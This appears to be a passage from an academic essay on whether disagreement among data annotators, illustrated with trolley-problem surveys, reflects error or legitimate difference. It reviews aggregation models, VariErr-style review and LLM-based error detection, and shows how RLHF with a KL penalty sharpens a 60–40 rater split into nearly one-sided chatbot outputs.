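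These examples are good evidence that a majority can't make a moral label true, but they don't support the suggestion, from the comparison with the ox, that moral questions have no true answers. If discrimination against Roma is wrong even where most people favour it, as Talat and colleagues believe, then some moral labels are correct regardless of what annotators say.

Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a model of people's moral views, not a moral authority, and its website warned against using its outputs as advice. Talat and colleagues reply that a system that gives moral judgements can't avoid being prescriptive. They seem right about the outputs Delphi actually produced, which were verdicts such as "It's wrong". A survey of annotators could show whether most of them thought an action was wrong, but not whether it was wrong. Jiang and colleagues counted the diversity of their annotators'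 judgements as a strength, which makes sense for a description of public opinion, but a single verdict can't express two conflicting judgements.

A developer who labels by majority vote will still have trouble with the footbridge case. If 51% of a population would push the man, a randomly chosen panel of five will vote to push about 52% of the time, so the label is close to a coin toss. In the switch case, where the figure is 81%, a panel of five will vote to divert about 95% of the time. That vote is repeatable within one population, but another population may vote differently.

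The same population may also judge a case differently later. In 1985, everybody Thomson had asked was against pushing. Awad and colleagues cite research showing that acceptance of this kind of sacrifice has risen steadily over several decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990, although they add that their own high figure may partly reflect who used the website. Thomson asked people informally, and her question was whether pushing is permissible, not whether the bystander should push. But her question ought to have made "yes" easier to say, because people who think the bystander should push presumably also think that he may. A majority label from the 1980s could therefore be the opposite of one from today for the same case.

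### Experts and theories

When most annotators misread a medical scan, a specialist can overrule them. The closest equivalent to that specialist for trolley cases is a moral philosopher. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and found that 68% would divert the trolley in the switch case, 8% would not, and 24% had another view or could not answer. When they repeated the survey in 2020, about 63% favoured diverting and 13% opposed it. In the footbridge case, about 22% favoured pushing the man and 56% opposed it.

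Philosophers lean the same way as other people on the switch case, but in the footbridge case they are much less willing to push than the visitors to the website. If expertise were the standard, the footbridge label would probably be "don't push". But there is no independent way to check whether philosophers are better at judging these cases. Comparing many of a radiologist's readings with later biopsies shows how reliable the radiologist is, but nobody has a similar record of which moral philosophers were right about killing one to save five.

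Experiments give some reason to doubt the reliability of philosophers' judgements about trolley problems. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 and 2015 that philosophers' verdicts on trolley-type cases depended on the order in which they read them, which no ethical theory treats as relevant to whether throwing a switch is permissible. In the 2015 experiment, philosophers were no less susceptible to this effect than other academics, and philosophers who claimed expertise on the issues in question were no less susceptible than those who did not.

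Specialists also defend all three possible answers in print, as the essays in *The Trolley Problem*, introduced by Lillehammer, show. Frances Kamm and William FitzPatrick argue that the bystander may divert the trolley, Thomson came to think that he must not, and Helen Frowe has argued that he must. Peter Graham replies that Frowe's argument assumes a duty to prevent harm to others whenever one can do so without violating anyone's rights or bearing an unreasonable cost, which he finds implausible. Frowe and Graham disagree about a moral principle, not about any fact of the case.

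A developer could choose an ethical theory and derive the labels from it instead of polling people. Hendrycks and colleagues did something similar in the ETHICS dataset, which labels each scenario under one of five specified schools of thought. A question such as "Does simple utilitarianism require the bystander to divert the trolley?" has a correct answer, and an annotator who says "no" has made a mistake. But that answer doesn't settle whether utilitarianism is the right theory, and the other theories give different labels for the same case.

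Choosing between the theories is hard without relying on the verdicts they are supposed to provide. Thomson rejected Foot's ranking of duties because it would forbid the bystander to throw the switch, and she was confident that he may. Many people reject simple utilitarianism because it requires the bystander to push the man off the footbridge. If a developer picks a theory because it gives the right answer in the switch case, the theory can't then serve as independent evidence for that answer. Thomson warned of a similar circularity in one explanation of her own case. If someone infers from the permissibility of turning the trolley that the man on the track has no right against being hit, they can't then use his lack of that right to explain why turning it is permissible.

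Choosing a simple theory also means overruling many people. Bruers and Braeckman (2014) review research showing that most people's intuitions fit neither utilitarianism nor what they call "pure" deontology, the rule that nobody may act in ways that harm people who were not already under threat. Someone who would divert the trolley but not push the man off the bridge breaks that rule in the first case and departs from utilitarianism in the second.

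### What people would say after full reflection

Nobody has observed which label people would give if they knew all the facts, had heard the best arguments and had thought about them without bias. Perhaps that is the right label, and using it as the standard would filter out order effects and prejudices. The available evidence comes from people who have reflected for a long time, and Thomson is an unusually well-documented example.

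In a 2008 paper, "Turning the Trolley", Thomson abandoned her view that the bystander may throw the switch. She imagined a switch with an extra setting, so that the bystander can do nothing, turn the trolley onto the one workman, or turn it onto himself. A summary for students from Oxford University Press gives the outline of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. It would be admirable for the bystander to turn the trolley onto himself, but morality doesn't require it.
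2. If he turns it onto the workman instead, he makes another person pay for his good deed, which is unacceptable.
3. If that is unacceptable when the bystander could have paid himself, it is also unacceptable when he has no such option.
4. So the bystander in the original case may not divert the trolley.

If this is right, the bystander, like the surgeon, may not kill one person to save five, so there is no moral difference between the two cases to explain.

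Other philosophers have rejected the argument. Shaver, in *Character and the Trolley*, objects that, on one reading, the third option adds nothing, since Thomson could simply have said that the bystander may not kill a man who hasn't consented. He also points out that if the bystander does nothing, five people die. Most people think that is worse than killing the one man, even though they know he hasn't agreed to die. Graham, in *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, finds her new position illuminating but mistaken, and FitzPatrick argues that she should have kept the old one.

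Thomson changed her mind because she thought of a new comparison and trusted it more than her earlier intuition, not because she learned a new fact about trolleys. Others examined the same comparison and were not persuaded by it. Several careful people therefore still disagree about the answer, and Thomson herself has given both.

This does not show that full reflection would leave people divided, since everyone involved may have missed a decisive argument. But anyone who relies on this standard needs a reason to expect agreement, and the evidence so far is not encouraging. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment, forcing participants to pause and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case did not reduce the effects of order and framing, though the pause was short. People also have to start reflecting from the convictions they already hold. If one person starts with the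 idea that numbers matter most and another with the idea that nobody may be sacrificed, both might reason without any mistake and still disagree. For now, full reflection gives no answer that could go into a dataset.

### A truth that nobody knows

Moral realists think that moral questions have true answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. A realist can accept everything said so far and conclude only that people don't know the answers. When specialists disagree about whether a recording shows ischemia, the patient still either has it or doesn't. On this view, one side in the trolley dispute is mistaken, even if nobody can tell which.

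Differences between cultures don't refute this. Lillehammer reports that Natalie Gold, who reviewed cross-cultural studies of trolley cases, accepts that some cultures could have a better grasp of the moral facts than others. Gold is more inclined to see the differences as evidence for constructivism, roughly the view that people construct moral truths rather than discover them. But she also describes the evidence as limited and its statistical significance as mixed, so it can't do much to settle a dispute about the nature of morality.

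The realist is right that disagreement doesn't prove there is no true answer, but the conclusion in step 4 was only that nobody has established which label is true, and a realist can agree with that. To mark an annotator's answer as an error, a project needs a way to tell that it is false, and the existence of a true answer doesn't provide one. Doctors know what sort of evidence would settle a dispute about ischemia, while philosophers don't even agree on what counts as evidence about the switch. In 1985, Thomson treated firm intuitions about cases as something a theory had to fit, whereas Joshua Greene, a psychologist who studies the mental processes behind trolley judgements, argues that some patterns in people's moral intuitions don't survive scrutiny.

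If each person is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and their mistakes are independent, an 81% majority in a large crowd is almost certain to be right. A realist might try to use the votes as evidence on this basis. The same reasoning explains why a panel of annotators can outperform its members at recognising cats, where someone can check how often the annotators are right. No one can check how often people are right about trolley problems without already knowing the answer.

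The assumption of independence is doubtful too. Awad and colleagues take the uniform ordering of the three cases as a sign that people share basic cognitive processes. A shared process might be a good guide to morality or a common bias, and the votes would look the same either way. If people's answers also depend on how easily they can replace their friends, they depend partly on something irrelevant to whether the bystander acts rightly.

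A soft label of 81% "divert" means that 81% of the people in a sample gave that answer. A realist shouldn't interpret it as an 81% probability that diverting is right. A person could accept the figure and still be almost certain that the majority is wrong.

### Whether 81% is enough

In many annotation projects, 81% agreement would be enough to accept a label. By the 66% threshold that Parrish and colleagues used for photographs, the switch and loop cases are clear, and only the footbridge case is ambiguous.

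The 81% figure is an average of national results from self-selected volunteers, so a representative sample might give a noticeably different one. But a better sample would only improve the estimate of what people think. Treating the majority's answer as the correct label also requires the premise that the majority is right about such cases. Anyone who accepts that premise without restriction must also accept that the bystander should push the man off the bridge, because 51% said so. Requiring a larger majority, say 75%, would avoid this, but then the switch case would have a true label and the loop case, at 72%, would not. It is hard to see how the extra track could justify that difference.

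Part of the objection does survive. The switch case is nothing like an even split. Most of the people who have answered it in large surveys would divert the trolley, and so would most philosophers. If a developer has to choose a single default and wants it to match common opinion, "divert" is the better choice. The claim that diverting is more acceptable than pushing has even wider support, since acceptance was higher for diverting in all 42 countries. (A simple utilitarian would reject it, because on that view the bystander must do both.)

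### Permissible, required or "would you"

Some of the disagreement may be about the question rather than the case. In 1985, Thomson noted that everyone she asked said Foot's driver may turn the trolley, and some said that he must. Researchers have since used different wordings. Awad and colleagues asked what the man "should" do, and *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents' Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* describes a study in which participants judged whether the act was "morally acceptable". Winking and Koster asked participants in one study whether they would do it, and had participants in another rate how acceptable it was.

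The wording can change a majority label even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose three annotators each hold a different one of the three possible views about the switch.

| Annotator's view | "Is it permissible to divert?" | "Is it required?" | "What should he do?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| He must divert | Yes | Yes | Divert |
| He may divert but need not | Yes | No | Either, so the annotator has to pick one |
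| He must not divert | No | No | Do nothing |

The majority label is "yes" for "permissible" and "no" for "required". For "should", it depends on which option the second annotator happens to pick.

"Would you divert it?" is a question about the annotator. Each person's true answer may be different, so there is no reason to expect one label for the item. People may also predict their own behaviour badly. In 2017, the science video maker Michael Stevens put seven people in what they believed was a real switching station, with a train heading for five workers, and five of the seven did not pull the lever. Seven people are too few to estimate a rate, but their behaviour shows why an answer to "would you" shouldn't be treated as a moral judgement.

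Researchers can also mislabel answers when they interpret them. In the study of adolescents, a "yes" counted as a utilitarian judgement and a "no" as a deontological one. That rule would label Thomson's 1985 answer to the switch case utilitarian, although she based it on rights and did not think the bystander was required to act. In a chapter that Lillehammer summarises, Guy Kahane and Jim Everett argue more broadly that some answers psychologists call utilitarian have little to do with utilitarianism as philosophers understand it. This kind of wrong label is correctable, because asking respondents for their reasons would expose it.

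A project that labels trolley cases should therefore ask one precise question. This would remove some of the disagreement, though the existing surveys can't show how much because they differ in their populations as well as their wording. An annotator who thinks diverting the trolley is required and one who thinks it is forbidden will still disagree, however carefully the developer phrases the question. Even one person's answer can change, as Thomson's did when she wrote in 1985 that the bystander may turn the trolley and in 2008 that he may not.

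Despite all three objections, we can conclude that none of the four standards has established one answer as correct when annotators are asked precisely whether the bystander may divert the trolley, with the facts fixed. There may still be a correct answer, and the majority may already be giving it.

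## Telling error from legitimate disagreement

Trolley cases are unusual because whoever writes them stipulates the facts. Most projects have only conflicting labels and must work out what caused the conflict, which they can't do from the labels alone, however many they collect.

Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question about one item, and the dataset records 640 yeses. Perhaps 900 of them meant "yes", but a badly designed form garbled the answers at the same rates that turned 90% into 64% for the cat photographs, making 280 of the labels wrong. Or the form may have worked perfectly and people split 64 to 36, so every label matches what the person answering thinks. Or the question may have a correct answer that only 64% of people know.

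Asking another million people wouldn't show which of the three explanations is right, because all three predict 64% "yes" for any number of people. In statistical terms, the explanations are not identifiable from this kind of data. The recorded share depends on at least three unknowns (the true share and the two error rates), and many combinations of them produce 64%. Choosing between the explanations requires an assumption or another kind of evidence.

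### The Dawid-Skene model

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known model that assumes every item has one true label. In their model, annotators differ in how accurately they report that label. A program starts by treating the majority's answer for each item as true. It estimates each annotator's error rates by comparing their labels with those answers, then recalculates the probability of each answer for each item, giving more weight to annotators who seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

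Suppose ten annotators label one item, and the program has estimated that each is right 80% of the time. Six say "yes" and four say "no". If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the annotators make mistakes independently, the odds in favour of "yes" are

$$\frac{0.8^{6}\times 0.2^{4}}{0.2^{6}\times 0.8^{4}}=\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{6-4}=4^{2}=16$$

Odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of 94%. If 100 annotators split 60 to 40, the odds are $4^{20}$, or about a trillion to one, although the same proportion of annotators disagree. The formula depends only on the size of the lead, so 501 votes against 499 would also give 94%.

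This calculation may be sensible for a photograph of a cat, but the 94% is misleading for a question on which people legitimately differ. The model only compares "yes is the true label" with "no is the true label", and gives no probability to the possibility that neither is.

Checking the model's fit would reveal a problem. If annotators were 80% accurate, the correct answer would get 60 or fewer of 100 votes on only about four items in a million, so a dataset with many such splits contradicts that assumption. But Chew and colleagues describe a 2009 extension called GLAD, in which items also differ in difficulty. It can fit a 60–40 split by treating the item as a hard question with one correct answer, which annotators get right 60% of the time. The odds for the majority answer are then $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300 to one, so the model is still nearly certain of it. Yet an easy question with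 no established answer can produce the same votes.

The model can also treat annotators who consistently hold a minority view as unreliable. Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Humans Hallucinate Too* that weighting annotators in this way risks marginalising unusual but internally consistent views. With two possible answers, someone who disagreed with the majority on most moral questions would get an estimated accuracy below 50%, and the model would then count their "no" as evidence for "yes".

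### Evidence beyond the votes

A project team can ask the same annotator again, ask for reasons, supply a fact missing from the item, or let annotators review one another. The typical result of each check depends on what caused the original label.

| Check | Slip | Sincere mistake | Missing fact | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same person again | The answer usually changes | The answer stays the same | The guess may change | The answer stays the same |
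| Ask for a reason | No reason fits the label | The reason relies on something false | The reason relies on an assumption about the missing fact | The reason gives weight to something that others weigh less |
| Supply the relevant fact | The second look exposes the slip | The answer changes, if the person accepts the fact | The answers converge | The split remains |
| Show the reason to other annotators | They reject it | They reject it, unless they share the mistake | They accept it as one possibility | They can follow it without agreeing |

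Asking each person again would distinguish the faulty form from the real split. If the 1,000 people keep their views and the form makes fresh errors each time, the two recorded answers would match for only about 60% of people. If the form works perfectly, they would match for everyone. With three answers from each person, a statistician could in principle estimate the true share and both error rates, as long as the errors are independent and the form gets most answers right. But people may repeat an answer because they remember giving it, and a person who sincerely believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will give that answer every time.

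Asking annotators to explain their choices can reveal honest mistakes. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared the labels in Anthropic's dataset of chatbot answers with the preferences of eight reward models, then had three people judge 160 of the examples again and give their reasons. They looked at examples where all eight models and most of the new annotators contradicted the original label, and attributed 64% of these to plain mislabelling. In one, a user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other activities, but the original rater preferred an answer that suggested board games again.

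The causes were very different when the three new annotators disagreed with one another. Mislabelling accounted for only 2% of these cases. In 37%, the annotators had different thresholds for a good answer, and in 29% they used different criteria. Another 28% involved subjective requests, such as travel tips, where one answer might suggest shopping and the other a zoo. Many of these items are underspecified, because knowing the user's tastes would settle which answer was more helpful. The percentages are rough because the researchers assigned the causes themselves from a small sample, but the difference in causes is large.

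Sometimes the missing information is a labelling rule rather than a fact about the item. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts according to whether they discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Their agreement was about 0.27, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They then wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, labelled the same texts again, and reached 0.64. Some of this gain may have come from thinking about the hard cases while they wrote the rules. But several language models that had only the written rules reached between 0.54 and 0.64 agreement with the three researchers.

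Finding out which rules are missing can take months. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran six language models on transcripts of tutoring sessions and picked out the remarks the models disagreed on most. Experts labelled some of these and gave their reasons, which a language model used to revise the labelling guide. Models that followed the revised guide matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a guide that experts had developed over six months. These figures measure how well a guide conveys the experts' decisions, not whether the decisions were right.

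### VariErr

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) combines reasons, a second look and peer review in one procedure. It uses 500 items chosen at random from ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per item. Each item has a context and a statement, and the annotator says whether the statement follows from the context, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

In the first round, four annotators labelled all 500 items. They could give an item more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people read all the anonymized explanations for each item, including their own, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, producing 7,732 judgements. Each annotator worked about 41 hours over the two rounds, which comes to around 20 minutes per item for the four combined.

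Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the people who gave it endorses their own explanation for it when they judge it again later. They therefore keep a minority label if at least one person who gave it stands by their explanation, even if everyone else rejects it.

In one item, for example, the context is that a newspaper's price for preprints (advertising inserts) "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". The statement is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5."

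| Label | Explanation | Does the author still accept it? | Other annotators who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | It is 5 dollars for a piece of newspaper | No | 0 of 3 |
| Neutral | The context mentions only how low the price may be | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Neutral | The context doesn't give a maximum price | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Contradicts | The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | No | 2 of 3 |

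In the first round, the four annotators used all three labels, and a reader who saw only the votes might have called the item ambiguous. In the second round, the annotator who chose "follows" and the one who chose "contradicts" both rejected their own explanations. Only "neutral" remained, which seems right, since a minimum price implies nothing about the maximum. Two of the other annotators accepted the mistaken reason for "contradicts", so a rule that relied on peers' judgments would have kept that label.

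Across the dataset, the annotators still accepted 1,712 of the 1,933 explanations they had written, or 89%. Of the 878 distinct labels at the start, counting each label once per item, 129 turned out to be errors. Removing the explanations that annotators had written but no longer accepted raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on the same kind of scale as before. Keeping only the explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted raised it to 0.69.

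The rise to 0.69 is partly automatic, because discarding labels that most people reject leaves labels that most people accept. The rise to 0.50 is better evidence of real errors, because each annotator judged their own labels. But the annotators had just read everyone else's explanations, and some may have given up a defensible label because they were outnumbered.

Much of the variation remained. The average item started with 1.76 different labels, and still had 1.50 after the authors' review and 1.28 under the stricter peer rule. Weber-Genzel and colleagues conclude that real errors often go unnoticed among legitimate differences, so people who want to preserve variation still have to look for mistakes.

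### Errors that their authors still believe

The definition misses a mistake if the annotator would make it again. In one VariErr item, the context says that students of human misery "can savor its underlying sadness and futility", and the statement is that they will be delighted to see how sad it is. One annotator labelled the statement as following from the context, because "can savor" implies "will be delighted". The annotator still thought so in the second round, so the label counts as valid, even though two of the other three annotators rejected the explanation. People can disagree about how much pleasure "savor" implies, but the explanation also treats something the students can do as something they will do, which looks like an error.

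Peer review would have removed that label, but it isn't always the more reliable check, as the newspaper item shows. Annotators or their peers rejected 153 explanations for "neutral" labels, and in 92 of these cases only the peers did. The 92 may include both mistakes the annotators stood by and sound minority readings, and a project would have to examine the reasons to tell them apart. If all four annotators shared a misconception, neither rule would expose it.

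The rule can also remove a good label because its explanation is bad. If only one annotator gives the right label and explains it clumsily, they may reject their explanation a month later even though they would choose the same label again.

Passing review also doesn't make a label inherently ambiguous. In another VariErr item, the context says that Tommy brings a picture down hard "on his head" as "he" steps through a doorway, and the statement is that Tommy hurt his head. Three annotators said that the statement followed, and one of them also gave "neutral" because the head might be another man's. Both labels passed review, so VariErr counts this as legitimate variation. But the item is underspecified. The context seems to come from a story, and the sentences around it would presumably show whose head it was.

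Chew and colleagues used the same dataset to test whether annotators share one truth or each have their own. When they counted a label as wrong if it differed from the consensus, the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. The odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items when they instead counted a label as wrong if the annotator later rejected it, so people were more likely to stand by their answers on the items that divided them.

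The ninefold increase is less impressive than it sounds, because Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous items from the annotations themselves. When annotators are divided on an item, their labels are bound to differ from the consensus more often. The second result is more informative. It would be expected if the annotators read these items differently, though it would also occur if they held firm but mistaken views.

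Chew and colleagues then modelled who accepted whose explanations. If everyone is trying to report the same truth, most of the variation should come from the items, because some are harder than others. If people have their own truths, more of it should come from the person who wrote the explanation and from pairs of people who tend to accept each other's reasoning. The estimated variance was 0.94 for items, 0.02 for writers and 0.23 for pairs. The largest variance, 1.16, was for the judges, some of whom were much stricter than others.

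Chew and colleagues conclude that the idea of individual truths describes the data better. This conclusion looks too strong, since in their results items mattered far more than writers or pairs, and a strict judge may simply expect more from an explanation. The pairs also include each annotator paired with themselves, so part of the pair effect may be people approving their own work. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators might agree because they share a crude habit, such as relying on words that appear in both sentences, and they say the method provides evidence of legitimate variation, not proof.

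### Automatic detectors

Because the review takes so much work, Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether automated methods could find the same errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious, and they counted how many of the first 100 were among the 129 errors.

| Method | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| Metadata Archaeology, which compares a label's history during training with those of known errors | 18 |
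| GPT-3.5 | 21 |
| Datamaps, which looks for labels that a model gives a low average probability during training | 24 |
| How few of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators chose the label | 35 |
| How few of the four annotators chose the label | 42 |
| GPT-4 | 46 |
| How few approvals the label's explanations got from peers | 47 |

The training-based methods did little better than chance. They treat labels that look unusual to a model as likely errors, but valid minority labels look unusual too. GPT-4 was the best of the automatic methods, yet of the 100 labels it ranked as most suspect, only 46 were errors, and at least 43 were valid labels on items with more than one valid answer. Deleting all 100 would have removed nearly as much legitimate variation as error.

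The comparison is uneven because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 saw the annotators' explanations, while the training methods had only the labels. The vote among the four annotators also had a built-in advantage. A label counts as an error only if everyone who gave it later rejects their own explanation for it, which is much less likely when three people gave it than when one did. Ranking labels by this vote and breaking ties with Datamaps worked best overall.

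Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, replaced the annotators in both rounds with language models. Four models wrote explanations for the 500 VariErr items and then scored how well each explanation supported its label. A label counted as an error if all its explanations scored below a chosen threshold. The models could skip any label they couldn't justify, but three of the four gave reasons for all three labels on essentially every item, whereas the human annotators justified an average of 1.76 labels per item. A plausible-sounding reason is therefore weak evidence that a label is defensible, at least when a language model supplies it.

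The scoring step corrected some of this excess. Scores were lower when a model scored several competing explanations together, and discarding the low-scoring ones generally brought the mix of labels closer to that of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators. This helped up to a threshold of about 0.8, after which the fit got worse. Zuo and colleagues also report that removing the errors found by language models improved later training more than removing those found by people. Their target was the distribution of human answers, though, so it would include any mistake that many of the 100 annotators shared.

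Chochlakis and colleagues took a simpler approach to emotions and moral judgements. They call a label reasonable if somebody who would have chosen differently can still accept the reasoning behind it. To test a label, they put a text and its label among the examples in a prompt, then asked a language model to label the same text again. If the model gave a different label when it could have just copied the original, they treated the original as suspect and the new label as a possible correction.

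The larger models usually copied the original labels but often replaced random ones. They copied different annotators' labels at similar rates, even when those annotators had low agreement. They were more likely to replace the aggregated label than any individual annotator's, which fits Kucharski's example of the Reddit comment whose aggregated label most of the annotators hadn't chosen. Six colleagues of the researchers, all young men, tended to prefer GPT-4's corrections over the original labels.

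The benefit for training was less convincing. When Chochlakis and colleagues corrected two emotion datasets in full, the F1 scores of smaller models rose only from 0.652 to 0.653 and from 0.689 to 0.692. When they corrected only the training labels and kept the original test labels, the scores fell to 0.642 and 0.680. The small gains appeared only when the method had also changed the test labels. The method also depends on what the language model already treats as plausible. On a dataset of reclaimed slurs, it worked noticeably worse with labels that assumed the writer belonged to the group in question. The researchers urge great caution in sensitive settings.

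### Texts that divide both people and models

Nakamura and colleagues studied where language models and people disagree. They repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts from each, and compared 13 models with three human coders. For each text, they set one coder aside and checked whether the other two agreed. In the seven studies with more consistent coders, the models matched the third coder 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when they disagreed, compared with the 50% that a coin flip would give. In the other seven studies, the rates were 81% and 65%.

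The models also disagreed with one another much more on the texts that the coders disagreed on, and so did 165 crowd workers, who labelled 20 texts from each study. Dsouza and Kovatchev found little overlap between the texts their students disagreed on and those their language models disagreed on, but those models were small.

The researchers reasonably conclude that a model's departure from a human label shouldn't automatically count as the model's mistake. They also attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the texts or the rules, but difficult texts with correct answers would produce the same pattern, because people and models both do worse on hard questions. The pattern is a good guide to which labels to review first, but the experiment with clearer rules is better evidence of ambiguity, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and agreement rose.

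For texts that remain ambiguous after review, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. Suppose 300 of 1,000 texts are a clear "yes", 600 are a clear "no" and 100 could be either. Counting all the ambiguous texts as "no" gives 30% "yes", and counting them all as "yes" gives 40%. A researcher can report that the share is between 30% and 40% without choosing a label for each ambiguous text.

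### Labels with no settled preference behind them

Xu, Santosh and Plank want developers to preserve disagreement because it reflects the diversity of human values. This reasoning holds only if the labels express what people value, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that labels often don't. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a chatbot on raters' preferences.) A rater who has no view about two answers still has to click on one, and recording that click as a minority opinion would preserve noise.

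Evidence that people answer questions without having opinions goes back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related on several issues. Survey researchers call answers given without a real opinion non-attitudes. Later work showed that people also form preferences as they answer, so details of the question affect the result. Some people choose A over B when comparing them directly but give B the higher score when rating each one, and people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% death rate.

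Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgements about chatbot answers are stable, especially when one answer is plainly better. They are more concerned about questions of harm, political neutrality or appropriateness, where a rater may never have considered the issue. They suggest testing whether a rater gives the same response on another day, with different wording, and with the answers reordered. A response that fails every test probably carries no information about the rater's values, but one that passes some of them may express a weak preference. For example, a rater who picks A in 75% of settings leans towards A.

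In two existing datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. These changes are large, but they don't show that the remaining labels are more accurate. Raters who click at random pull averages towards the middle of the scale, so removing them would help. But the inconsistent raters might also differ from the others in background or outlook, in which case the filter could remove a real point of view along with the noise.

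A consistency test has one advantage over the Dawid-Skene model, which compares each rater with all the others. The test compares raters only with themselves, so someone with an unpopular but firm moral view would pass. However, it can't detect when raters interpret a question differently. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will look reliable, and the difference would show only if someone asked them what they meant.

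People can also answer inconsistently for good reasons. Few people have thought harder about the trolley problem than Thomson, but her answer changed between 1985 and 2008, so she would have failed a consistency test that compared the two. Repeating a question within a few weeks makes such changes of mind less likely, but someone who is seriously torn may still answer differently each time. That person still has a moral view, which is that the case is close.

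VariErr's annotators still accepted 89% of their own explanations after a month or more, which is somewhat reassuring. But it is easier to recognise a reason as sensible than to reach the same answer again, and these were trained annotators judging sentences rather than raters judging values. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students were not fully consistent with themselves when they judged chatbot answers.

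Testing for settled preferences requires data that most projects never collect. Chew and colleagues note that datasets rarely include both repeated judgements and a round of review. If a public dataset has one click from one rater for each pair of answers, nobody can tell from the clicks which ones reflect a firm conviction and which came from a rater who had no opinion and clicked only to continue.

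## What training on ambiguous labels does to a model's outputs

Suppose 100 raters compare two chatbot answers to a trolley question. Answer A is that the bystander is allowed to divert the trolley, and answer B is that he isn't. The answers are equally clear and polite, and 60 raters prefer A. Everyone understood the question and would vote the same way next week, so none of the 40 votes for B is a slip. A developer can train a chatbot on these votes in several ways, which lead to very different outputs.

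### A 60–40 item in training

The simplest way is to train a model to predict all 100 votes with a cross-entropy loss. The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the model gives A a probability of 60%.

If the developer first reduces the votes to a majority label, the target for A becomes 100%. The loss then keeps falling as the model's probability for A approaches 100%, and the 40 votes for B have no effect. On the original votes, a model that gives A 99% has an average loss of 1.85, while one that gives each answer 50% has a loss of 0.69.

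Chatbots usually learn from such votes in two stages. In the first, a reward model learns to give each answer a score $r$, commonly with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters, and a gap of zero means 50%. The reward model also trains with cross-entropy, so if it learns from all the votes, its best prediction is again 60%. The gap that produces this prediction is

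$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}=0.405$$

Up to this point the training has lost nothing, since anyone who knows the gap can work out the split. (With a majority label, no finite gap would be large enough, and the scores would move apart until something else stopped them.)

In the second stage, the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. Let $p$ be the probability that the chatbot gives answer A, and suppose that it starts at 50%. Training then maximises

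$$p\,r_A+(1-p)\,r_B-\beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{0.5}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.5}\right]$$

The first two terms are the average score. The bracket, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot has moved from 50–50, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The slope of the whole expression is zero when

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}=\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

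With a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the chatbot gives answer A about 98% of the time.

| Raters who prefer A | Score gap | Chatbot gives A, $\beta=1$ | Chatbot gives A, $\beta=0.5$ | Chatbot gives A, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 81% | 1.45 | 81% | 95% | over 99.99% |

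The second stage has this effect because each percentage point of probability moved from B to A raises the average score by the same amount. The votes for B made the score gap smaller, but the average score is still highest when the chatbot always answers A. Only the penalty keeps some probability on B, and it does this by pulling the chatbot towards its starting point of 50–50, which has nothing to do with how the raters voted.

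The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the split exactly, that A and B are the only possible answers, and that training continues until it reaches the best value of $p$. The result also depends on the penalty weight, which differs between projects and is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores. The starting point matters less, since a chatbot that answered A only 40% of the time at first would still end up answering A 97% of the time.

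### Removing errors and removing views

This second stage is a form of sharpening. If a chatbot starts at 50–50 on the item, a penalty weight of 0.1 produces the same split as lowering the temperature to 0.1 in a model that had learned the 60–40 split.

Sharpening helps when the less likely answers are independent mistakes, as with the chess models that outplayed the people whose games they had learned from. On the trolley item, it removes an answer that 40 of the 100 raters preferred and that nobody has shown to be wrong. Sharpening uses only the probabilities, so it treats scattered mistakes and a minority's considered view the same way.

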